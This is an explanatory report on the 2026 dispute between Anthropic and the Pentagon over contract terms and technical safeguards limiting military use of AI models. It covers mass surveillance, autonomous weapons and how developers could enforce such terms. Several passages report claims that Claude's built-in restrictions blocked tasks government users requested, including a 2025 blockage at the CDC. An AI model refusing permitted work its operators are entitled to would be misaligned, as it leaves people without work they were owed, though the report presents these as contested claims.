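# Contractual prohibitions and technical safeguards in the military use of AI models

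## How can a developer limit military use of its model, and why is this disputed?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose. The same model can summarize a company's sales reports or an intelligence agency's intercepts. A developer that sells to a military may want to allow most uses but forbid some. It can write the limits into a contract, keep technical control over where and how the model runs, or have its own staff work alongside the users.

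In 2026, limits of this kind led to a public conflict between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, and many of the documents use that name. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, meaning the large-scale collection or analysis of information about people inside the United States, or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful purpose, and it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain when the company would not agree. OpenAI and Google, which make ChatGPT and Gemini, signed agreements that accept the general principle of allowing every lawful purpose.

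An earlier dispute over military AI arose in 2018, when Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage as part of targeting. Several employees resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). Google was deciding whether to sell at all, whereas Anthropic wanted to sell and still rule out certain uses. That is harder because the seller must restrict a product that someone else is using.

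### From the developer to the military user

A developer seldom deals directly with the officer or analyst who uses its model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. A cloud provider usually runs the model in its data centers, so a developer without the right provider may be unable to reach military users. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, its models were not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* (2026).

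Often there is also an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the military. Anthropic's integrator has been Palantir, a software company. The military used Claude through that partnership in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The finished system then goes onto a government network. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet and admit only people with security clearances. Work on them includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

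In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the federal trial court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic's models reach the Pentagon. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it enters operational use, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback. Anthropic cannot see what users type. To update a deployed model, it has to train a new one to replace it, rather than patch it as a software company would patch a program.

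The chain affects how well a developer can limit military use because each handover puts another party between the developer and the people using the model. The partner platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work, but an officer planning a mission might never have read it.

### Written terms, technical control and embedded staff

Under a usage policy, a customer agrees in writing not to use a model for listed purposes. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Such a policy can name prohibited purposes in plain words, though it relies on the customer to keep its promise. The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

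Technical controls act on the model itself or on the machines that run it. The simplest example is the cloud-only deployment described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The model stays in data centers, users reach it over a network, and OpenAI puts no copy on a drone or other field device. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment, in which the model runs on the device itself. OpenAI also keeps what it calls its safety stack, which combines refusals (a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests) with monitoring and with classifiers, separate programs that score requests or answers and can flag or block them.

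Under the same agreement, OpenAI sends forward-deployed engineers, who have security clearances and work on site with the customer, and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop". An engineer who helps a unit set up a tool for sorting reports may learn what the reports are for, which a classifier reading one request at a time may be unable to tell.

OpenAI argued that its combination of measures gave better protection than a usage policy alone, and that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the two companies also differed in the contract terms they would accept, which complicates the comparison. OpenAI accepted, with conditions, a term that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic would not accept such a term without two unconditional exceptions.

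### The dispute from July 2025 to November 2026

- July 14, 2025: The Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported. Anthropic's restrictions on Pentagon use were already in force.
- Fall 2025: The Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to military and civilian personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.
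- January 9, 2026: In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.
- February 24: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".
- February 26: Anthropic refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.
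- February 27: President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems on national security grounds. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks the same day.
- April 27: Google extended its existing contract to classified networks, for "all lawful use". The terms are reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), and close to 600 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the deal.
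- August 27: The Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- September 25: In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different statute, with one of three judges dissenting. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, was still predicting the answer on November 20.

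### Anthropic's reasons for keeping limits

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracies, and allowed that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But in Anthropic's view, today's models are not reliable enough to operate fully autonomous weapons. A language model can produce answers that its trainers did not intend, and the federal court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that this risk rises when a model acts with little or no human supervision. An analyst who receives a bad summary can check it against the original reports, but no one would be there to catch a weapon's misidentification of a bus if it could fire without human approval. Amodei added that fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied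 on for the judgment that professional troops exercise every day, and that the guardrails they would need do not exist yet.

A supplier has some standing to judge whether its model is reliable enough for use in weapons, since it has trained the model and seen it fail. In an email to the Pentagon on January 15, Amodei based the proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and said he did not want to second-guess how the military conducts operations. On this reading, the weapons limit reflects what the models can safely do, and it should end if they become reliable enough. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research toward that, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

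The surveillance argument is different because better models make the problem worse. Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and piecing together the records of millions of people would once have taken an impossible number of investigators. A capable model can do it automatically, so a practice that stayed small because labor was scarce can become mass surveillance without anyone breaking a law. If that is right, a contract term tied to "lawful use" gives no protection, since it allows what legislators have not yet addressed. Anthropic also had a moral reason that does not depend on current law. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

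Anthropic stressed that it supported all other lawful national security uses and that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single mission. The Pentagon had also worked under the restrictions for some time, and while they were in place it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one without such limits.

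### The Pentagon's reasons for refusing them

The Pentagon's first reason is that military decisions should be made by elected leaders and the officials they appoint, acting under laws passed by Congress, because a company's executives don't answer to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

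Even someone who supports Anthropic's two limits has reason to take this argument seriously. A supplier that may forbid surveillance could also forbid a use that person supports, and very few companies make the best models. A senior official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" Claude for specialized government work and that replacing it quickly would be difficult. When a military depends that heavily on one supplier, the supplier's terms start to limit what it can do, much as public policy does.

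The second, practical reason is that the restrictions could disrupt an operation under way. The same official said that both of Anthropic's categories had considerable gray area, and that the Pentagon could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block one. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot falls in this gray area, because it selects and attacks targets by itself but is hardly what most people picture when they worry about killer robots. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at one meeting that the Pentagon call them in real time to get an exception. If so, an officer with only minutes to act would have to wait for the company to answer.

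The D.C. Circuit accepted much of this. It noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

Hegseth's strategy adds speed as a third reason. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend). The strategy therefore calls for models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic takes nearly the opposite position on weapons, treating a model's unreliability as a reason to wait.

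The evidence for the operational worry is mixed. One known blockage, in 2025, affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude had been used in the overseas operation, the Maduro raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters. The court papers describe what looks like the same episode without naming the operation, and neither side disputes there that Amodei told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection. Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting, but the Northern District of California found that the company could not access a model once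 it was deployed.

The Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's terms is also odd if its main concern was that a model might fail during an operation. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, including the right to run and update classifiers, which can stop a model mid-operation in a way that a written prohibition cannot. Axios reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which is more consistent with that concern. OpenAI's case suggests that the Pentagon cared at least as much about who decides what is allowed as about the chance of a refusal.

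The dispute depends heavily on what "lawful" use means, and neither side has a complete answer. Rosen, at Oxford, argued in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that existing law leaves large gaps on both surveillance and autonomous weapons. The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, is an internal Pentagon policy and not a statute, so a promise to follow the rules on weapons is partly a promise to follow rules the Pentagon can rewrite. That weakens the democratic argument against company limits, which is most persuasive where elected legislators have set limits themselves. It does not follow that companies should set them instead, and Rosen thinks contracts are a poor substitute for proper governance. But Congress was far from passing limits on military AI in April 2026, so for now contracts and technical safeguards provide much of the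 restraint that exists.

### Two test cases

These safeguards work very differently depending on the use, so it helps to specify two uses first, each corresponding to one of Anthropic's exceptions.

In case A, a Pentagon office buys location records of US residents from commercial sellers without a warrant, and its analysts merge them into individual profiles. Each record contains only a device, a place and a time. The analysts ask a model to write code that cleans the files, to match devices to home addresses, and then to describe each person's habits: where they work and worship, which clinic they visit, and whom they regularly meet. They send hundreds of separate requests over a network. They believe the work is legal and do not tell the developer about it.

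Hardly any single request in case A looks alarming. Cleaning a table of coordinates is the same task for a delivery company as for a surveillance program. Whether it counts as surveillance depends on where the data came from, how many people it covers and what the office does with the result. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

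In case B, a group of drones selects and attacks targets with no human approving each attack. A commander gives the group an area to search and a description of what to hit, such as a certain type of armored vehicle. The D.C. Circuit described a single strike as a sequence in which a system identifies and classifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for engaging it are met, and launches the weapon. The group remains in case B despite the commander's initial order, because no one reviews the individual targets. A drone that steers itself toward a vehicle a pilot has picked out falls outside case B, because a person has approved that attack.

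The Pentagon has shown interest in similar technology. According to Tom's Hardware, it ran a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and Google withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. One project in Hegseth's strategy would develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

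A language model in such a group might run aboard the drones and assess their camera footage. Or it might run in a distant data center, where it turns the commander's spoken order into instructions and divides the targets among the drones over a radio link, while smaller programs on board recognize the targets and aim. Case B includes both arrangements.

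## What do the written terms prohibit?

Anthropic's terms prohibit both of these uses, even where the law allows them. The terms that OpenAI and Google accepted are harder to apply. Most of their limits depend on existing law, Pentagon policy or how much human oversight is "appropriate", and the Pentagon is usually the first to interpret these standards.

### Which texts are public

Hegseth's memo of January 9 is public in full, but only parts of the companies' terms are. The best evidence of Anthropic's terms is the August ruling in its favor, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It quotes a filing that describes the company's usage policy for the Pentagon as having always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". That description leaves out any definitions the policy may contain.

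OpenAI published excerpts from its contract on February 28 and two further clauses on March 2. Tillipman (2026), an associate dean at George Washington University's law school, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that OpenAI has not said what kind of contract it signed, and considers any analysis incomplete without the full text. The terms may have changed since the excerpts were published. On March 4, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

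Google's terms are public only through press reports. The Information quoted parts of the contract in April, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) repeats the quotations.

| Text | Surveillance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | No "lethal autonomous warfare" |
| OpenAI, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" | Model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
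| OpenAI, March 2 | Model shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | No published change |
| Google, April | Model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Model "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Pentagon memo, January 9 | "Any lawful use" | "Any lawful use" |

### What "any lawful use" means

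The Department of War memo is an instruction to Pentagon officials, so it binds a developer only through the contract the developer signs. Hegseth left it to the Pentagon's head of acquisition to draft the clause by July 8.

A contract with only that language prohibits only what the law already prohibits. An officer who used a model to plan an illegal search would break the law with or without the contract. The language also lets the Pentagon judge, at the time of use, what is lawful. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", because a contractor that disagrees usually has to object afterwards.

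Hegseth's demand for models free of "usage policy constraints" may cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Tillipman reads it that way, so that a model trained to refuse a lawful request would also be unacceptable. The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies, whose purchasing it handles.

OpenAI's contract also lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Those conditions add little by themselves, since the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and the published text does not name the protocols. Any real limits must come from the more specific sentences that follow.

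### OpenAI's surveillance terms

The February text has three sentences on surveillance. In the first, the Pentagon promises that its intelligence activities will handle private information in line with authorities including the Fourth Amendment (which forbids unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The second prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The third rules out use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the use of the military as police) and other laws permit it.

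The word "unconstrained" weakens the prohibition, because almost any government program has some constraint, such as a rule that analysts must log their searches or delete records after five years. Read literally, the sentence would allow the monitoring of millions of people under such a rule. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" refers back to the same list of laws.

Those laws leave the gap for purchased data that Amodei warned about. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a week or more of a person's past location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether the government may buy similar records. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available data. FISA mainly governs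 electronic surveillance, such as wiretaps, rather than purchases.

In February, OpenAI nevertheless wrote that its contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance was not a lawful use. None of the sentences it had published from the contract by then quite did that, though the one about unconstrained monitoring came closest.

The March additions, which followed a backlash from employees and the public, are much better on this point. The first is the ban on intentional domestic surveillance. The second records that the Pentagon understands this ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Neither clause contains the word "mass", so they could cover surveillance of a single person. In that respect they go further than Anthropic's restriction.

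Critics have focused on two phrases. The first is "intentionally", along with "deliberate" in the second clause. If an analyst asked the model to find everyone who met a suspected foreign agent, and the model produced profiles of 3,000 Americans who happened to visit the same airport, the Pentagon could say it had intended to investigate only the agent. Tillipman argues that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products. Lawyers who spoke to the Financial Times had the same concern, according to The Decoder.

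The other phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", opens the March ban. It could mean that the ban agrees with the law, or that the ban applies only as far as the law does. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favors the second reading, under which the Pentagon could decide that a lawful purchase of data was allowed.

There is a good argument against that reading. If the ban extended only as far as existing law, the clause about commercial data would have almost no effect, since existing law arguably allows the government to buy such data. Lawyers usually prefer an interpretation that gives every clause some effect. The Pentagon also agreed to a statement of its own understanding, which would be awkward to disown later. So the March text is probably a real prohibition on deliberately profiling Americans with purchased data, though a determined Pentagon lawyer would have some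 basis for arguing otherwise.

In response to such doubts, OpenAI has said publicly that it is "confident" the Pentagon cannot use its models for mass surveillance, because of the contract combined with existing law and the safety stack, with its own cleared staff as additional assurance. It also says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. That exclusion is not in the contract language OpenAI quoted, and it would not stop an office outside those agencies from doing similar work.

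A smaller gap is that the terms may not protect everyone living in the United States. Under FISA, a "U.S. person" is mainly a citizen or permanent resident. If OpenAI's contract uses the same definition, its surveillance terms would not cover a foreign student living in Ohio. Anthropic's term "Americans" is similarly ambiguous.

### The phrase the Pentagon reportedly wanted deleted

Amodei described the dispute over the wording on purchased data in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published in early March. He wrote that near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused to delete the phrase, which Amodei called the one line that "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about".

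This is one side's account, from a memo that also harshly attacked OpenAI and the administration. It is consistent with the court's finding that the two sides were still negotiating after the February 27 announcements, when the Pentagon wrote "we are very close here". A disagreement over one phrase would explain that message, but so would several other small disagreements.

Even if Amodei is right, the Pentagon might have had a reason to accept OpenAI's clause on commercial data on March 2. That clause bans intentional surveillance, which depends on purpose, and the Pentagon can describe a purpose in more than one way. A ban on analyzing bulk data leaves less room for interpretation because an analyst can tell whether a file holds the movements of two million people. The Pentagon might therefore have accepted OpenAI's clause because it left more room for work it considered legitimate, such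 as looking for foreign spies in a large commercial dataset. Without the full drafts, it is hard to say whether the Pentagon wanted to keep that option open or simply thought Anthropic's phrase was too broad.

### Google's "should not be used for"

In the reported Google text, the parties name domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses that the model "is not intended for, and should not be used for", and they add the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally create duties with "shall" or "will", as OpenAI's does. "Should" usually expresses an expectation, and "not intended for" is typical of product warnings. This wording might help Google deny responsibility for misuse, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the Pentagon broke a promise.

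Google also agreed that it has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That may be slightly too strong, because a court could give some weight to a purpose both parties had agreed on. Still, the veto clause makes it difficult to treat the sentence as a binding limit on any use the Pentagon considers lawful.

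The sentence is also ambiguous. "Without appropriate human oversight and control" clearly qualifies autonomous weapons, but it might also qualify surveillance. If it does, Google did not even express disapproval of properly supervised mass surveillance. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity, since it names both uses and then adds "without appropriate human oversight".

### Case A under each text

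In case A, analysts buy location records, merge them into profiles of US residents and ask a model where each person works and worships.

Anthropic's policy prohibits this if it covers enough people to count as "mass" surveillance. Ten thousand profiles would surely qualify, but forty might not. Any dispute would be about scale, and the legality of the purchase would not settle it.

Whether OpenAI's February text prohibits the monitoring depends almost entirely on how the Pentagon reads the law. Its lawyers could argue that commercially available records are not "private information", or that the office's internal rules constrained the monitoring. The most useful limit is the requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose. An office that profiled people without such a purpose would seem to violate that requirement, provided the project counts as an intelligence activity.

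The March text prohibits case A on its most natural reading. The analysts are using purchased data to track people, and the profiles are the aim of the project rather than a by-product, so the Pentagon would struggle to argue that the tracking is not done "intentionally". Its best argument would be that the purchase was lawful and that the ban does not cover it, because the ban is "consistent with applicable laws". The analysts believe their work is legal, so they might adopt that argument in good faith and never ask OpenAI.

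Under Google's terms, case A should not happen, but Google has no say over lawful decisions. A contract with only "any lawful use" language allows the project if buying the records is lawful. Under both contracts, the dispute is about surveillance law, and the developer can contribute little to it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what law and Pentagon policy require, and the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Weapons that a person can watch and switch off also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

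Under the directive's definition of a group, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who tells drones to attack a certain type of armored vehicle anywhere in an area, as in case B, has therefore not selected their targets, so the drones are autonomous weapons under the directive.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary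 for acquisition before fielding. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is now the under secretary for research and engineering.

The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request more input. They also check the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and they need a legal review. None of this requires a person to approve each attack. A commander's decision to send the drones into a particular valley for an hour could be enough human judgment if the officials considered it appropriate. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the requirement as not clearly defined.

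Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). An analysis in Lawfare described the belief that it bans autonomous weapons as a widespread misperception, inside the Pentagon as well as outside. The Decoder's account of Amodei's memo refers to a Pentagon policy that requires a human in the loop for firing weapons. If that policy is Directive 3000.09, the account overstates how strict it is.

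Some weapons do not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need". The directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to a model that just recommends targets to a human officer.

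### Who can change the directive

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, as it did in 2023. Hegseth's January memo created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in a statute. He listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, so it seems the board could waive at least some of the directive's requirements.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update it and told him to review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and keep adversaries from manipulating hastily fielded systems, for example to cause an incident that leads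 an ally to close its bases to US forces.

Congress could make the rules harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The draft would require weapons to let operators intervene and the military to keep records of how each system selected its targets. But the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons. Passing the bill would not turn OpenAI's clause into a ban.

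### Does OpenAI's contract fix today's rules?

In response to the concern that Hegseth could loosen the rules, OpenAI says the Pentagon would still have to meet the current standards, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this claim.

The contract gives a date for one reference, citing Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023", which suggests the parties meant that version rather than whatever version was in force. But that sentence concerns verification and testing. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to what "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. The surveillance terms refer to "applicable" directives and "applicable law", which would normally mean the rules that apply when someone uses the model. The years in "National Security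 Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times.

An unpublished clause might freeze all of these rules as they stood on the signing date. Tillipman rightly notes that nobody can assess how the freeze works without the full agreement. Based on the published text alone, the 2023 testing standards probably stay in the contract, while the rules on human control and surveillance probably change with the law and Pentagon policy.

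A complete freeze would also restrict weapons less than OpenAI's statement suggests. It would preserve the 2023 directive, including the exemptions, the waiver and the option for senior officials to approve a weapon that selects its own targets. OpenAI's clause depends on the phrase "human control", which the directive never uses. The Pentagon could argue that the directive requires only appropriate judgment, so the clause rules out very little. OpenAI could reply that the parties must have meant something by "human control", most obviously the directive's standard of human judgment. Even then, the clause would require only the flexible standard that the reviewers apply.

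### Case B under each text

In case B, drones search an area and attack a type of armored vehicle with no person approving each target.

Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers this, at least where the model identifies the vehicles or decides which ones to attack. It is less certain that the ban applies if the model only turns the commander's spoken order into instructions and smaller programs do the rest. Definitions in the policy might settle that, but the term has no standard meaning. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. As with "mass" surveillance, though, Pentagon officials' approval would not make the use acceptable under Anthropic's terms.

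OpenAI's contract would allow case B in some circumstances. If the three officials approved the drones, or the deputy secretary waived the review, the Pentagon could argue that no law or policy required further human control. It could also argue that a model in a data center did not "independently" direct anything, since a commander gave the order. OpenAI's stated red line rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract adds two conditions, and either could allow case B. OpenAI's claim that its models cannot power autonomous weapons under the deal therefore relies heavily on cloud-only deployment and the safety stack.

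The testing sentence would still apply. If the Pentagon sent the drones out without realistic tests, it would violate the published terms regardless of its view on human control. This usefully limits unreliable weapons, and reliability is much of Anthropic's concern, but it does not stop a well-tested drone from choosing its own targets.

Google's reported text is broader than OpenAI's in one way, because it mentions "target selection", so it could apply to a model that picks targets without guiding the weapon. But the Pentagon can call its own oversight "appropriate", much as it can under the directive, and the sentence still uses "should" rather than "must".

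A contract with only "any lawful use" language allows case B if the attack complies with the law of war and other applicable law. Violating the directive might not breach such a contract, because breaking an internal policy is not necessarily unlawful. OpenAI's clause is stronger here because it refers to Pentagon policy as well as law, but the Pentagon writes that policy.

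## Can a developer enforce a written prohibition against a government?

A developer can usually enforce a usage term only after the government has broken it, and the remedy is mostly money. A court is very unlikely to order a military office to stop using a model for a forbidden purpose. The developer can try to negotiate stronger remedies before it signs, but how much it can negotiate depends on the type of contract. Anthropic's lawsuits in 2026 challenged the company's exclusion from government work rather than a breach of its usage policy, so they did not test whether a developer can enforce such a prohibition.

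Suppose the developer in case A finds out that a Pentagon office is profiling US residents with purchased location records, which the developer's contract prohibits. The office thinks the work is allowed and continues.

### Standard procurement contracts

Sovereign immunity protects the federal government from lawsuits it has not agreed to, so for a long time suppliers could rarely sue it. Congress gradually relaxed the rule for contracts, according to *Contract Disputes Act* by ACUS, a federal agency that studies how the government works. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 now governs most disputes under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing.

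The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a process that starts with informal negotiation. If that fails, the supplier sends a formal claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency. The supplier can challenge the officer's decision before a board of contract appeals or in the US Court of Federal Claims.

A developer can file a claim seeking an interpretation of the contract as well as money. In case A, the developer could ask the contracting officer to confirm that the ban on surveillance covers purchased location records. This is probably its most useful option under the act, because a favorable answer would give the analysts a clear rule. But the contracting officer works for the Pentagon, and an appeal could take years.

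A claim for money is harder. The developer has to show that the breach caused it a loss, but in case A the people harmed are those whose movements the office profiled, and the developer may have lost only some of its reputation, which is difficult to price. The developer also has to name a fixed sum. In *HEALTHeSTATE, LLC v. United States* (2026), a software company's claim failed in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal contract cases, partly because the company had calculated the amount in four ways and got four different answers.

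The developer may have to keep supplying the model during a dispute. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes two versions of the standard disputes clause. The basic version requires a supplier to keep working during disputes "under" the contract, meaning those for which a contract clause provides a remedy, such as a price adjustment after the government orders a change. Alternate I also covers disputes that are only "related to" the contract. A government breach of a usage term is probably only "related to" the contract unless a clause provides a remedy for it. A developer might therefore be entitled to stop after a serious breach under the basic version, but under Alternate I it would have to keep supplying the model to the analysts whose use it disputes.

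Tillipman describes this kind of enforcement as "primarily reactive, not preventive". A decision on case A might come two years after the office finished its profiles.

The government can leave a contract much more easily than the supplier can. *Tools of the Trade*, by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the government may end any FAR contract "for convenience" at any time, as long as it pays a settlement. An agency that finds a usage term inconvenient can therefore pay the settlement and buy from a competitor, while the supplier has no matching right to end the contract.

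### Other transaction agreements

Many AI deals probably fall outside these rules. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a March 2025 Pentagon memo made other transaction agreements a default for buying software through the department's main software program. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was a two-year prototype deal of this type, and Tillipman notes that press reports suggest other AI deals also use such agreements.

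The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, so the developer has no automatic right to take a claim to a board, but also no automatic duty to keep working during a dispute. The parties can copy the standard dispute procedures into their agreement, write their own or include none.

In principle, this allows much better protection than a standard contract. For case A, the developer could ask for the right to suspend one office's access within a day, while an arbitrator with a security clearance decides whether the office's work is surveillance. It could also ask for a fixed payment for each breach, so that it wouldn't have to prove a loss.

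But the Pentagon has little reason to agree, since a right to suspend access is close to the "veto power" Hegseth objected to. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. If she is right, OpenAI probably did not get a broad right to suspend service over a disputed use.

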